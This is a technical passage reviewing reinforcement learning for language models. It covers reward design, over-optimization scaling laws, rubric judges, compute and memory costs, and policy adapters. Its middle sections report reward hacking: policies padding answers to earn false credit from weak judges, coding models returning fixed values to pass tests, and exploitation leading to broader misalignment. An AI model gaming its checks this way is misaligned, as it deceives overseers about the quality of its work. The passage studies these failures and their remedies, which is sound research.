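Reward training without prior imitation did poorly on two tasks that the pretrained model could hardly do: writing a sentence from given words and describing a table. The KL penalty made things worse on these tasks because it tied the policy to a starting model that produced nonsense, and the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Using a reference model that had already learned from examples reduced the problem.

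Ramamurthy and colleagues used the film reviews to compare two ways of collecting and using data. One is to collect positive reviews for the model to imitate. The other is to label reviews as positive or negative, train a classifier on the labels and use it as the reward. They found that the learned reward produced more positive text than imitation did, even when imitation had five times as much data. Labeling a review is also less work than writing one.

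Removing the KL penalty from PPO on the same task raised the sentiment score from 0.60 to 0.84. It also raised perplexity from 33.8 to 41.9, so the policy scored higher but wrote worse prose.

### Answers that a program can check

Sentiment classifiers make mistakes, and a model trained to score well on them learns to exploit those mistakes. For some tasks, a short program can check whether an answer is right, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used such programs at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 using only reinforcement learning, without example solutions.

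A template required the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to the format, and did not depend on how the model reasoned. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its result in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases.

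At each step, the software sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions and updated the model with GRPO, which uses a group baseline instead of a value model. Over 10,400 steps, the model produced about 5.3 million outputs. The maximum output length was 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 afterward.

DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. During training, the share it solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average for human participants. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the share to 86.7%. The outputs also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and began to include checks of earlier steps and alternative approaches. Nobody had written examples of this or rewarded it directly. It presumably became more common because it led to correct answers more often.

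The gain is far larger than any in the translation experiments of 2015 to 2021, partly because the starting model already solved about one problem in six. The reward was also harder to game than BLEU, since a model can't get the right number by copying the style of a correct solution.

Qualities that the reward did not measure got worse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The KL penalty might have prevented this, but DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a third reward, the share of words in the intended language. This made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

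DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. But no program can check whether a general answer is helpful, so the company had to use a learned reward model for ordinary conversation. It limited this reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, since more steps risked reward hacking.

### Written rubrics

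Many tasks lie between a math problem and a matter of taste. A good answer to a medical question has to get several facts right and leave out dangerous advice, but it has no single correct wording. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a written checklist for each question. A second language model, the judge, decides which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the weighted share:

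$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. A rubric with one item that a program can check gives the same kind of reward DeepSeek used for correct answers.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential items (the formula and the dose of 150) and three important ones (the reason for a partial dose, the worked calculation and the use of the patient's data). It also has an optional item on the meaning of one lab value and an item on the pitfall of ignoring the risk of overcorrection.

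In the version with fixed weights, an essential item counts 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3. Suppose an answer calculates everything neatly and explains the lab value, but then recommends all 780 units, five times the recommended dose, without a warning. It still earns 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.7, or 51% of the full reward.

A second version passes the whole rubric to the judge, which returns one rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall, perhaps because the judge can mark an answer down for a single serious mistake.

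The team trained a model with seven billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In one comparison, they trained variants on 3,500 of the conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. Imitating expert answers scored 20.4%, and training with a reward from a judge without a rubric scored 23.9%. Using a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer scored 31.7%. Rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8%, and rubrics that a language model derived from reference answers scored 35.9%. Model-written rubrics scored only 32.0% when the language model had no access to reference answers, so most of the value seems to come from the expert knowledge in the rubrics.

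These figures probably overstate the progress, because the test resembles the training. HealthBench also grades by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main results. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the best variant's relative improvement over training with a judge that had no rubric was 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

Developers can also mix the two kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

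### When a reward can teach

This kind of training needs more than a scoring rule to work. OpenAI's guide for customers of its training service lists other conditions. The model must sometimes succeed at the task and must have room to improve, as the router example showed. According to the guide, qualified experts working independently should also agree on the answer, or the task is too ambiguous, and the answer should be hard to guess.

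When a model guesses correctly, the update strengthens the whole output, including the reasoning that came before the answer. In OpenAI's security example, the label has three possible values, so a model that picks one at random is right a third of the time. Good and bad reasoning then earn similar rewards. The guide suggests splitting the classes more finely or asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice.

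How often the model must succeed depends on how many outputs the software samples. If it draws 16 per question, as DeepSeek did, and the model succeeds once in 100 tries, about 15% of the groups contain at least one success. At one success in 1,000 tries, fewer than 2% do. The model learns nothing from the other groups, because all 16 outputs are failures.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens when the success rate is zero. Their task was to find a route through a star-shaped network, from the center to the end of one particular arm. On the hard version, with ten arms of ten nodes each, a model with 1.5 billion parameters never found the route. A plain reward for correct routes therefore taught it nothing. They then tried three more elaborate methods meant for sparse rewards:

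- One estimates the value of each reasoning step by continuing from it several times.
- One adds rewards for steps that improve the chances of a second model, the "prover".
- One encourages varied attempts, so that at least one of several might succeed.

All three also failed. On an easier version, with three arms of three nodes and an initial success rate of about 20%, every method worked.

The first of the three methods fails because, if every continuation fails, every step has the same estimated value of zero, and the detailed rewards are no more informative than the plain one. The second method also failed, even though Prakash and Buvanesh gave it provers that solved the hard task 65% or 85% of the time. These provers did produce rewards that varied from step to step, but the model's output degenerated into repeated characters, probably because the provers worked too differently from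 the model being trained.

Adding easier problems did work, but only some kinds helped. When half of the training set was networks with five arms of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones too, with the plain reward and an unchanged algorithm. With two-arm networks as the easy half, it learned to try two arms and give up, and with very short arms it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half.

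The experiments used one small model and one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately excluded the most common remedy, training on some example solutions first. Still, the result supports OpenAI's condition, because reinforcement learning could spread a skill the model already had, or build on it in steps, but none of the methods worked when the model had no initial skill.

### Over-optimization

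If a reward meets these conditions, the score will usually rise. Whether the answers also improve depends on how closely the reward matches what its author wants. In the earlier summarization project, people's opinion of the summaries fell while the learned reward kept rising. Measuring this carefully takes many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the human judges.

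The researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They labeled pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a policy against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and tracked the gold reward. In nearly every case the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

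The curves have simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward is approximately

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. The gain is back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start.

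With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at a distance of 4.5 with a gain of 1.8, and at a distance of 12.2 the policy is no better than when it started. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the peak moves to 10.3 and the gain rises to 3.1. A larger reward model has roughly this effect, since the team found that $\beta$ fell as the model grew while $\alpha$ hardly changed. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that this work gave no explicit law for the effect of the amount of data.

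Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The formula there is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

with its own values of the constants. They chose it from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted what would happen with up to 60,000. Over-optimization therefore doesn't require any change to the parameters. A firm that can only query a closed model, and picks the best of many answers with a flawed scorer, runs the same risk.

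Part of the explanation is statistical. If the proxy equals the true quality plus random noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. When quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better in true quality. Such noise alone would only slow the improvement. True quality falls only if the proxy has a systematic error that the policy can exploit, such as a preference for length.

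In these experiments, the KL penalty, a popular safeguard, did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, which ending training early would also do. The team cautioned that this result may depend on their settings. It is compatible with the film reviews, where removing the penalty ruined the prose, because staying close to the starting model limits how bad the policy's writing can get.

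A policy with six billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at nearly the same distance. That is mildly reassuring, but the gold standard is itself a language model, so it and the proxies may share blind spots that people would not have.

### How models exploit rubrics

Rubrics were supposed to be harder to exploit than a single learned score, since each item is explicit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues had developed their method. They trained the same model with two judges: GPT-4o-mini, which the earlier work had used, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results.

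At regular intervals, the team took the rubric items that the policy's judge newly counted as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end most of the policy's apparent gains were false credit. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

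Both judges made the same mundane errors. They accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part item, read an unstated claim into the text, or gave credit for the right topic without the right fact. The proportions of these errors were nearly the same for both, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many.

HealthBench scores confirmed that the policy itself had become worse. The model with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one with the stronger judge improved until the end of training.

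A better judge could not fix the rubric's flaws. The panel preferred the trained model when it graded with the rubric, but leading models that compared the answers without any rubric preferred the model from before the training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Most rubric items give credit for including something, so a longer answer with more claims has more chances to satisfy them, and few items penalize padding or mistakes. The judges without a rubric are language models too, so their preference doesn't settle which answers are better, but the pattern is what the bicarbonate example would lead us to expect.

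Several remedies have appeared, and they act at different stages:

- The stronger judge has the best-documented effect, roughly a sevenfold reduction in false credit, at a higher cost per answer.
- Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no panel. The software has the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then computes how probable those answers are without it. When this probability stops rising, the policy has stopped absorbing what the rubric asks for. In all four runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score was highest, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.
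- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy never trains on exactly the same checklist twice. This makes it harder to exploit one badly worded item, but it can't supply an item that nobody wrote.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins.

Such remedies are hard to compare when the judge's flaws aren't known in advance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built a test environment in which they give the judge a known bias and can see when the policy begins to exploit it.

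### Misbehavior beyond the task

A policy that pads medical answers gives worse medical answers. There is evidence that learning to exploit a reward can also change a model's behavior outside the training task, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports training runs in which some models learned to exploit their reward and others never did. Models' scores on separate tests of misaligned behavior clearly worsened when they began exploiting the reward. The others showed no such change, so reward training by itself was probably not the cause.

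One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior or presents it as acceptable, then removes the instruction afterward. This is meant to teach the model to cheat when asked, rather than in general. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with such prompts exploited the reward but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never exploited it.

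The same study tried to reach this result without the prompt. It first trained the model on synthetic documents which said that exploiting a reward is compatible with being well aligned. The model then expressed this belief consistently, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but this did not prevent the wider misalignment. A model's statements about cheating therefore seem to be a poor guide to how cheating will affect the rest of its behavior.

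*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) measured the effect on the cheating itself. It trained a model with seven billion parameters on solutions to coding problems that return a fixed value to pass only the given test case. The inoculating prompts told the model to care only about the tests. Even when every example was a cheat, the model trained with two of the four prompts later wrote correct code more often than before the training. When only half of the examples were cheats, all four prompts had this effect. However, the model was trained to imitate prepared cheats, while in reinforcement learning it would find them itself.

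Anthropic cites work by Azarbal and colleagues in which using the technique during reinforcement learning also reduced reward hacking. In Anthropic's own tests, it was hard to predict which prompts would work well, and in some cases the protection weakened with more passes through the training data.

The reward model can go wrong in the same way as the policy. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models that were trained on harmful examples in one narrow area and then preferred harmful advice in other areas. The two models based on Llama did so in 86% to 97% of test pairs. A harmless training set of the same kind did not have this effect. Yet both Llama models lost less than 5.5 points on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and still scored higher than an untouched model based on Qwen. A developer who chose a reward model by its benchmark score might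 therefore pick one of the damaged models, and then reward a policy for harmful advice on subjects the harmful examples never covered.

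## By 2023: the memory and computing needed to update a large model

Someone with a good reward function still needs the hardware to train a model with it. In 2023, Lu and colleagues described fine-tuning a model like GPT-3 as "extremely costly". The cost depends on how much memory and computation the training needs, and we can estimate both from the number of parameters.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

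Software usually stores each parameter of a running model as a 16-bit (2-byte) number, so GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take 350 GB. The large accelerators of 2023 (graphics processors built for this kind of work) had 80 GB of memory each, so running the model required at least five of them.

Training needs several more numbers for every parameter. One is the gradient. Two more come from the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. The usual choice is Adam, which stores two running averages for each parameter, together called the optimizer state. If $g$ is the latest gradient of the quantity to maximize, and we leave out two small corrections, Adam does this:

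$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose a parameter's gradient is 0.001 every time. Then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both settle at 0.001, and the parameter moves by $\eta$ at each step. If the gradient instead alternates between 0.001 and −0.001, these values nearly cancel in $m$. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9, the parameter moves back and forth by only about 5% of $\eta$. This damping is useful in reinforcement learning, where a handful of sampled answers gives a noisy gradient, but it requires storing $m$ and $v$ for every parameter.

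The steps are also too small for 16-bit numbers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The largest model's learning rate was about 0.000005 when it was trained on example answers. A 16-bit number near 0.05 can only change in jumps of about 0.00003, so rounding would erase a typical step. The software therefore keeps a second copy of every parameter as a 32-bit number, adds the small steps to that copy, and makes a new 16-bit copy for the next round of calculations.

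Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up the bytes for each parameter:

- 2 for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for the 32-bit copy
- 8 for the two running averages, at 4 each

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, eight times the memory needed to run the model. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. Updating a model with 175 billion parameters therefore takes 2.8 TB, which would fill 35 accelerators with 80 GB each.

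This total leaves out activations, the intermediate results of running the model on a text, which the software needs again when it calculates the gradient. The memory they take up grows with the length and number of the texts. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, training GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens at once took about 60 GB for activations, compared with 24 GB for everything in the list above. Discarding most of the activations and recalculating them when needed reduced this to about 8 GB but required about a third more computation. A similar model with 100 billion parameters needed about 60 GB for activations even with this method.

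No single accelerator can hold 2.8 TB, so the software has to split it across several. The simplest way to train on several accelerators is to keep a complete copy of everything on each one and have each process different texts. On accelerators with 32 GB of memory, this failed for models above 1.4 billion parameters. ZeRO instead gives each accelerator only a share of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state, and the accelerators send one another the pieces they need. With 64 accelerators, each holds one sixty-fourth of the total. Dividing everything this way increases communication by about 50%.

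However, *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) notes that with methods like this, the accelerators together must still have enough memory for the whole training state. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper and more plentiful, but Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving data to it and back took up to half the training time.

### The four models in PPO

Imitation training uses one model, whereas PPO usually uses four: the policy, the reward model, the reference model for the KL penalty, and the value model for the baseline. Training updates only the policy and the value model, so those two each take 16 bytes per parameter, while the frozen reward and reference models each take 2.

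OpenAI's 2020 summarization project used four models of the same size. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the policy and the reference model at 175 billion parameters but used a reward model and a value model of only 6 billion each:

| Model | Bytes per parameter | InstructGPT | All four with 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 2,800 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 350 GB | 350 GB |
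| Reward model | 2 | 12 GB | 350 GB |
| Value model | 16 | 96 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Total | | 3,258 GB | 6,300 GB |

By this count, InstructGPT needed at least 41 accelerators of 80 GB, and would have needed 79 with four full-size models. OpenAI also kept a running average of the policy's parameters during training, which takes another 350 to 700 GB if it stays on the accelerators.

The smaller reward and value models seem to have done little harm to quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model with 175 billion parameters could predict human choices better, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model. In their preliminary tests, reward models with 6 billion parameters led to equally strong policies.

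Later developers often removed the value model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent systems for training reasoning models often use GRPO, largely because omitting the value model saves memory and simplifies training at scale. In the full-size case, this would reduce the memory needed from 6.3 TB to 3.5 TB. Replacing the reward model with a short program would reduce it to 3.15 TB, and dropping the KL penalty would remove the reference model too, leaving 2.8 TB for the policy. Even then, training would need 35 accelerators unless the developer trains fewer parameters, as with LoRA, or stores them in fewer bytes.

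### Operations per token

To process a token, a language model performs about 2 operations per parameter, one to multiply the parameter by a number and one to add the product to a running sum. The count is the same whether the model is generating the token or scoring it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. The extra 4 come from calculating the gradient. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that this requires derivatives for both the parameters and the activations, and each set takes about as much work as running the model forward. These counts exclude attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total.

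For a model with 175 billion parameters, generating or scoring one token takes about 350 billion operations, and training on it takes 1.05 trillion. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Researchers often express such numbers in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. This estimate for GPT-3 is therefore about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, and OpenAI's published figure is 3,640.

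With PPO, each token goes through several models. If the policy and the reference model have $N$ parameters, the reward model $N_r$ and the value model $N_v$, the cost per token is about

$$\underbrace{2N}_{\text{generate}} \;+\; \underbrace{2N + 2N_r + 2N_v}_{\text{score}} \;+\; \underbrace{6N + 6N_v}_{\text{update}}$$

When all four models are the same size, the total is $20N$ operations per token, more than three times the $6N$ of imitation training. The value model accounts for $8N$ of this. With InstructGPT's smaller reward and value models, the total was about 1.81 trillion operations per token, and those two models accounted for only 3% of it.

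### Why generation is slow

Generation accounts for a small share of the operations but can take most of the time. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023), from the Microsoft team behind a widely used training library, puts generation at about 20% of the computation in its PPO runs. The formula gives the same share, $2N$ out of $10N$, because the reward model in those runs was tiny.

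The delay occurs because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next, and the hardware reads all the parameters from memory for every token. Five A100 accelerators, each reading about 2 TB per second, need about 35 milliseconds to read 350 GB. At full speed, they would need about 0.2 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. When generating a single answer, they therefore spend more than 99% of the time waiting for data.

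During training, the answer already exists, so the software can process all its tokens at once and read the parameters once for hundreds of tokens. To generate an answer in Yao and colleagues' runs, the policy had to run once for each of the 256 tokens, while the update needed only a few passes over the complete text of 512 tokens, including the prompt.

Generating many answers in parallel helps because each read of the parameters then serves all of them. But each unfinished answer also takes up memory, and a large model leaves little free. Yao and colleagues found that efficiency fell from 66 billion to 175 billion parameters because there was less memory for large batches.

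Better software made a large difference. Yao and colleagues estimated that existing systems reached less than 5% of what the hardware could do. Their system divided up the model one way for generation and another for training, and it generated text up to nine times as fast as one common alternative. Even then, reinforcement learning took 10.8 of the 13.6 hours in a complete run with a 13-billion-parameter policy. The rest went to imitating example answers and training the reward model.

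### InstructGPT's computing bill

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report that training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, 1.6% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Training on example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a little over 0.1% of the pretraining figure. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably didn't go to reinforcement learning. The first PPO models had become worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation, and a stronger KL penalty lowered the reward without fully restoring the scores. OpenAI therefore mixed in ordinary pretraining text, using eight times as many pretraining examples as sampled answers. The paper gives only the total, but its settings allow a rough breakdown:

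- There were 256,000 sampled answers. If each filled the maximum of about 2,000 tokens with its prompt, that is 524 million tokens, or about 11 petaflop/s-days at 1.81 trillion operations per token.
- The pretraining examples, at the same length, come to 4.2 billion tokens. At 1.05 trillion operations each, that is about 51 petaflop/s-days.

The sum of 62 is slightly above the reported 60, as we'd expect if many answers were shorter than the maximum. So the reinforcement learning itself may have taken only about 0.3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 0.2% by dividing the 524 million tokens by the 300 billion used in pretraining, which leaves out the mixed-in text and the extra models.

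These percentages are for fairly short training runs with short answers. Besta and colleagues write that training the best reasoning models takes millions of GPU-hours. InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days would take about 9,000 GPU-hours on A100s running at half their peak speed.

### Cheap for OpenAI, expensive for a university

Reinforcement learning's small share of the total compute, 1.6%, matters most to a company that has already pretrained its model. Meta trained OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, on 992 A100s, according to *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022). At half of peak speed, a cluster like that could do InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days in about nine hours, or somewhat longer because generating text uses the hardware inefficiently. Pretraining GPT-3 would take the same cluster more than three weeks.

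A university group might have one machine with eight A100s. The same calculation gives 48 days, which is slow but perhaps bearable. Memory is the bigger problem, because the training needs more than 3,200 GB and the machine has at most 640 GB. Training more slowly doesn't help, since a single update step needs as much memory as a month of training. Not counting activations, the eight A100s have room for PPO with four models of about 17 billion parameters each.

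Reward training was easily feasible below that size. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for comparing methods that learn from human feedback, PPO reached its best results in less than two hours on a single machine with eight A100s. The InstructGPT experiments also suggest that a small model can be good enough, since people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version's answers to those of the original GPT-3. But they compared answers to the kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers sent, and a small model may still lack knowledge or skills that a task requires. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter version with the same reward and value models as before would need about 131 GB of memory, most of it for the value model.

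Yao and colleagues put the PPO stage for OPT-175B at 20 hours on 64 rented A100s, or about $5,120. Their run used 135 million tokens, far fewer than InstructGPT's. At the same rate, 524 million tokens would cost about $20,000, which many research grants could cover once. That figure excludes any pretraining text mixed in.

These prices are based on measured speeds, and they don't all describe the full update that Lu and colleagues had in mind. The system can save memory with LoRA, but Yao and colleagues do not state which runs used it. For 175 billion parameters, they list 64 accelerators with 5,120 GB in total, enough to update the whole model. But they also list a run with a 66-billion-parameter policy on eight A100s. By the 16-byte count, the policy and its reference model alone would need 1,188 GB, nearly twice what the machine has, so that run must have trained fewer parameters or kept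 part of the data elsewhere.

A research project also usually takes more than one run. OpenAI tried three learning rates just for the supervised stage that prepared the largest model for PPO, and researchers often need several attempts to get the reward right. Ten runs at $20,000 come to $200,000, before salaries. In 2023, "extremely costly" was a fair description for a group that had to use its own machine or wanted to experiment freely, but an exaggeration for a single rented run on an open-weight model.

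Lu and colleagues also considered GPT-3 too expensive to run in the training loop even without updating it, since it would have to write every sampled answer. Freezing a model of this size reduces the memory it needs from 2.8 TB to 350 GB, but it still generates text slowly, one token at a time.

### A full copy for every objective

Updating all the parameters produces a complete new model. If the router firm trains a model with 175 billion parameters to give short support answers, the new model takes up another 350 GB. A second version for sales emails takes 350 GB more. To continue the training later, the firm would also have to keep the 32-bit copy and the running averages, which add 2.1 TB for each version.

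Disk space for at least a few versions is affordable. Serving them costs much more, because each version needs its parameters in accelerator memory whenever it answers. At the $4 per accelerator-hour that Yao and colleagues' prices imply, keeping one version on five A100s costs about $175,000 a year, even if customers ask only a few questions a day. With a thousand objectives, a provider would need 5,000 accelerators to keep every version ready. It could instead load each version on request, but reading 350 GB at 10 GB per second takes 35 seconds, which is a long wait for a customer.

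Separate copies also lose the efficiency of writing many answers in parallel. When a thousand customers share one model, the hardware can serve many of them each time it reads the parameters, but with private versions it must read a different 350 GB for each customer.

OpenAI didn't need a separate copy of InstructGPT for each group of users because it trained toward one objective, the preferences of its hired labelers, and served the result to everybody. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that no single system can match everyone's preferences at once. They suggested models that different groups could easily fine-tune or could steer by stating their preferences. Groups that steer the model can share one copy, while full fine-tuning would require a copy for each group.

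## 2023: training a small model beside a frozen one

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its parameters private, as it had with GPT-3. Customers could pay to have GPT-3 fine-tuned on their example texts, but OpenAI would not train either model toward a customer's reward. A university group therefore could not train these models toward its own reward, even if it could rent enough hardware.

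Two months later, Lu and colleagues proposed Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA) to avoid this. They left the large model unchanged and trained a much smaller one, the adapter, to correct the large model's choice of each token. Reinforcement learning rewards the text the two models write together but updates only the adapter.

### Multiplying two sets of probabilities

At each step, both models calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software multiplies the two probabilities for each token and divides by the total:

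$$p_{\text{combined}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z_t}\; p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; p_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the frozen parameters of the large model (the base), $\phi$ denotes the parameters of the adapter, and $Z_t$ is the sum of the products over all tokens. The two models must use the same list of tokens so that each token has a probability from both models to multiply.

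Suppose there are three possible tokens. The base gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the adapter gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.06, 0.18 and 0.03, and dividing each by their sum, 0.27, gives combined probabilities of about 0.22, 0.67 and 0.11. The second token becomes the most likely. The third is still the least likely because the base gave it only 0.1, even though the adapter gave it three times the probability of the first.

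An adapter that gave every token the same probability would change nothing. To turn the base into another policy $q$, the adapter's probabilities must be proportional to $q/p_\theta$. In principle this can produce any policy, as long as the base gives every token that $q$ needs a nonzero probability. However, the adapter is a small model that has to compute the right correction for every text. It can easily learn to avoid insults or to finish sooner, but if the base lacks the information needed to reset a particular router, the adapter would have to supply it.

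The logarithm of the combined probability shows why training can leave the base alone:

$$\log p_{\text{combined}} \;=\; \log p_\theta + \log p_\phi - \log Z_t$$

The first term doesn't depend on the adapter, so its derivative is zero. With respect to the adapter's logit for token $i$, the derivative of the whole expression is 1 minus the combined probability of $i$ if the software sampled that token, and the negative of that probability otherwise. If the software samples the second token in the example and the text has an advantage of 1, a step of size 1 changes the three logits by −0.22, +0.33 and −0.11. This is an ordinary policy-gradient update in which the base's probabilities appear only as fixed numbers, so it doesn't matter who calculated them or where.

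Lu and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters as the adapter in most of their tests. At 16 bytes per parameter, updating it takes about 12 GB of memory, compared with 2.8 TB for GPT-3. Each new objective adds an adapter file of about 1.5 GB instead of another 350 GB copy of GPT-3.

The adapter starts as a pretrained language model, so it changes the base's output distribution even before training. If both models assigned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined probabilities would be 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, a more peaked distribution than the base's alone.

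### A stand-in for the large model

The software needs the base model's probabilities during training as well as afterward. The adapter for reducing toxic text was trained for 18,000 steps on 64 texts each, or about 1.15 million texts counting repeats, and GPT-3 would have had to process all of them. To avoid that expense, Lu and colleagues trained the adapter with a smaller model, then used the finished adapter with GPT-3.

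The stand-in can be an older or smaller relative of the base, such as GPT-2, or a copy made by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the large model's answers to a set of prompts. Lu and colleagues needed distillation for the task of writing a sentence with given keywords in a given order, because an ordinary GPT-2 could not do it at all. They trained GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to reproduce GPT-3's outputs.

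An adapter trained beside a stand-in learns to correct the stand-in's mistakes, which helps GPT-3 only if GPT-3 makes similar mistakes. The toxicity results suggest that a stand-in closer to GPT-3 works better. An adapter trained beside ordinary GPT-2 reduced GPT-3's toxicity score from 0.275 to 0.150, while one trained beside a distilled copy of GPT-3 reduced it to 0.101.

### Toxicity, keywords and dialogue

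The toxicity test is the one from the Quark project, with 25 continuations of each prompt. The score here is the highest Perspective rating among the 25, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all prompts:

| Base | Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 0.527 | 11.31 |
| GPT-2 | PPO on the model's own parameters | 0.218 | 14.27 |
| GPT-2 | Quark on the model's own parameters | 0.196 | 12.47 |
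| GPT-2 | Adapter | 0.138 | 11.94 |
| GPT-3 | None | 0.275 | 10.65 |
| GPT-3 | Further training on non-toxic text | 0.254 | 20.19 |
| GPT-3 | Adapter trained beside GPT-2 | 0.150 | 10.34 |
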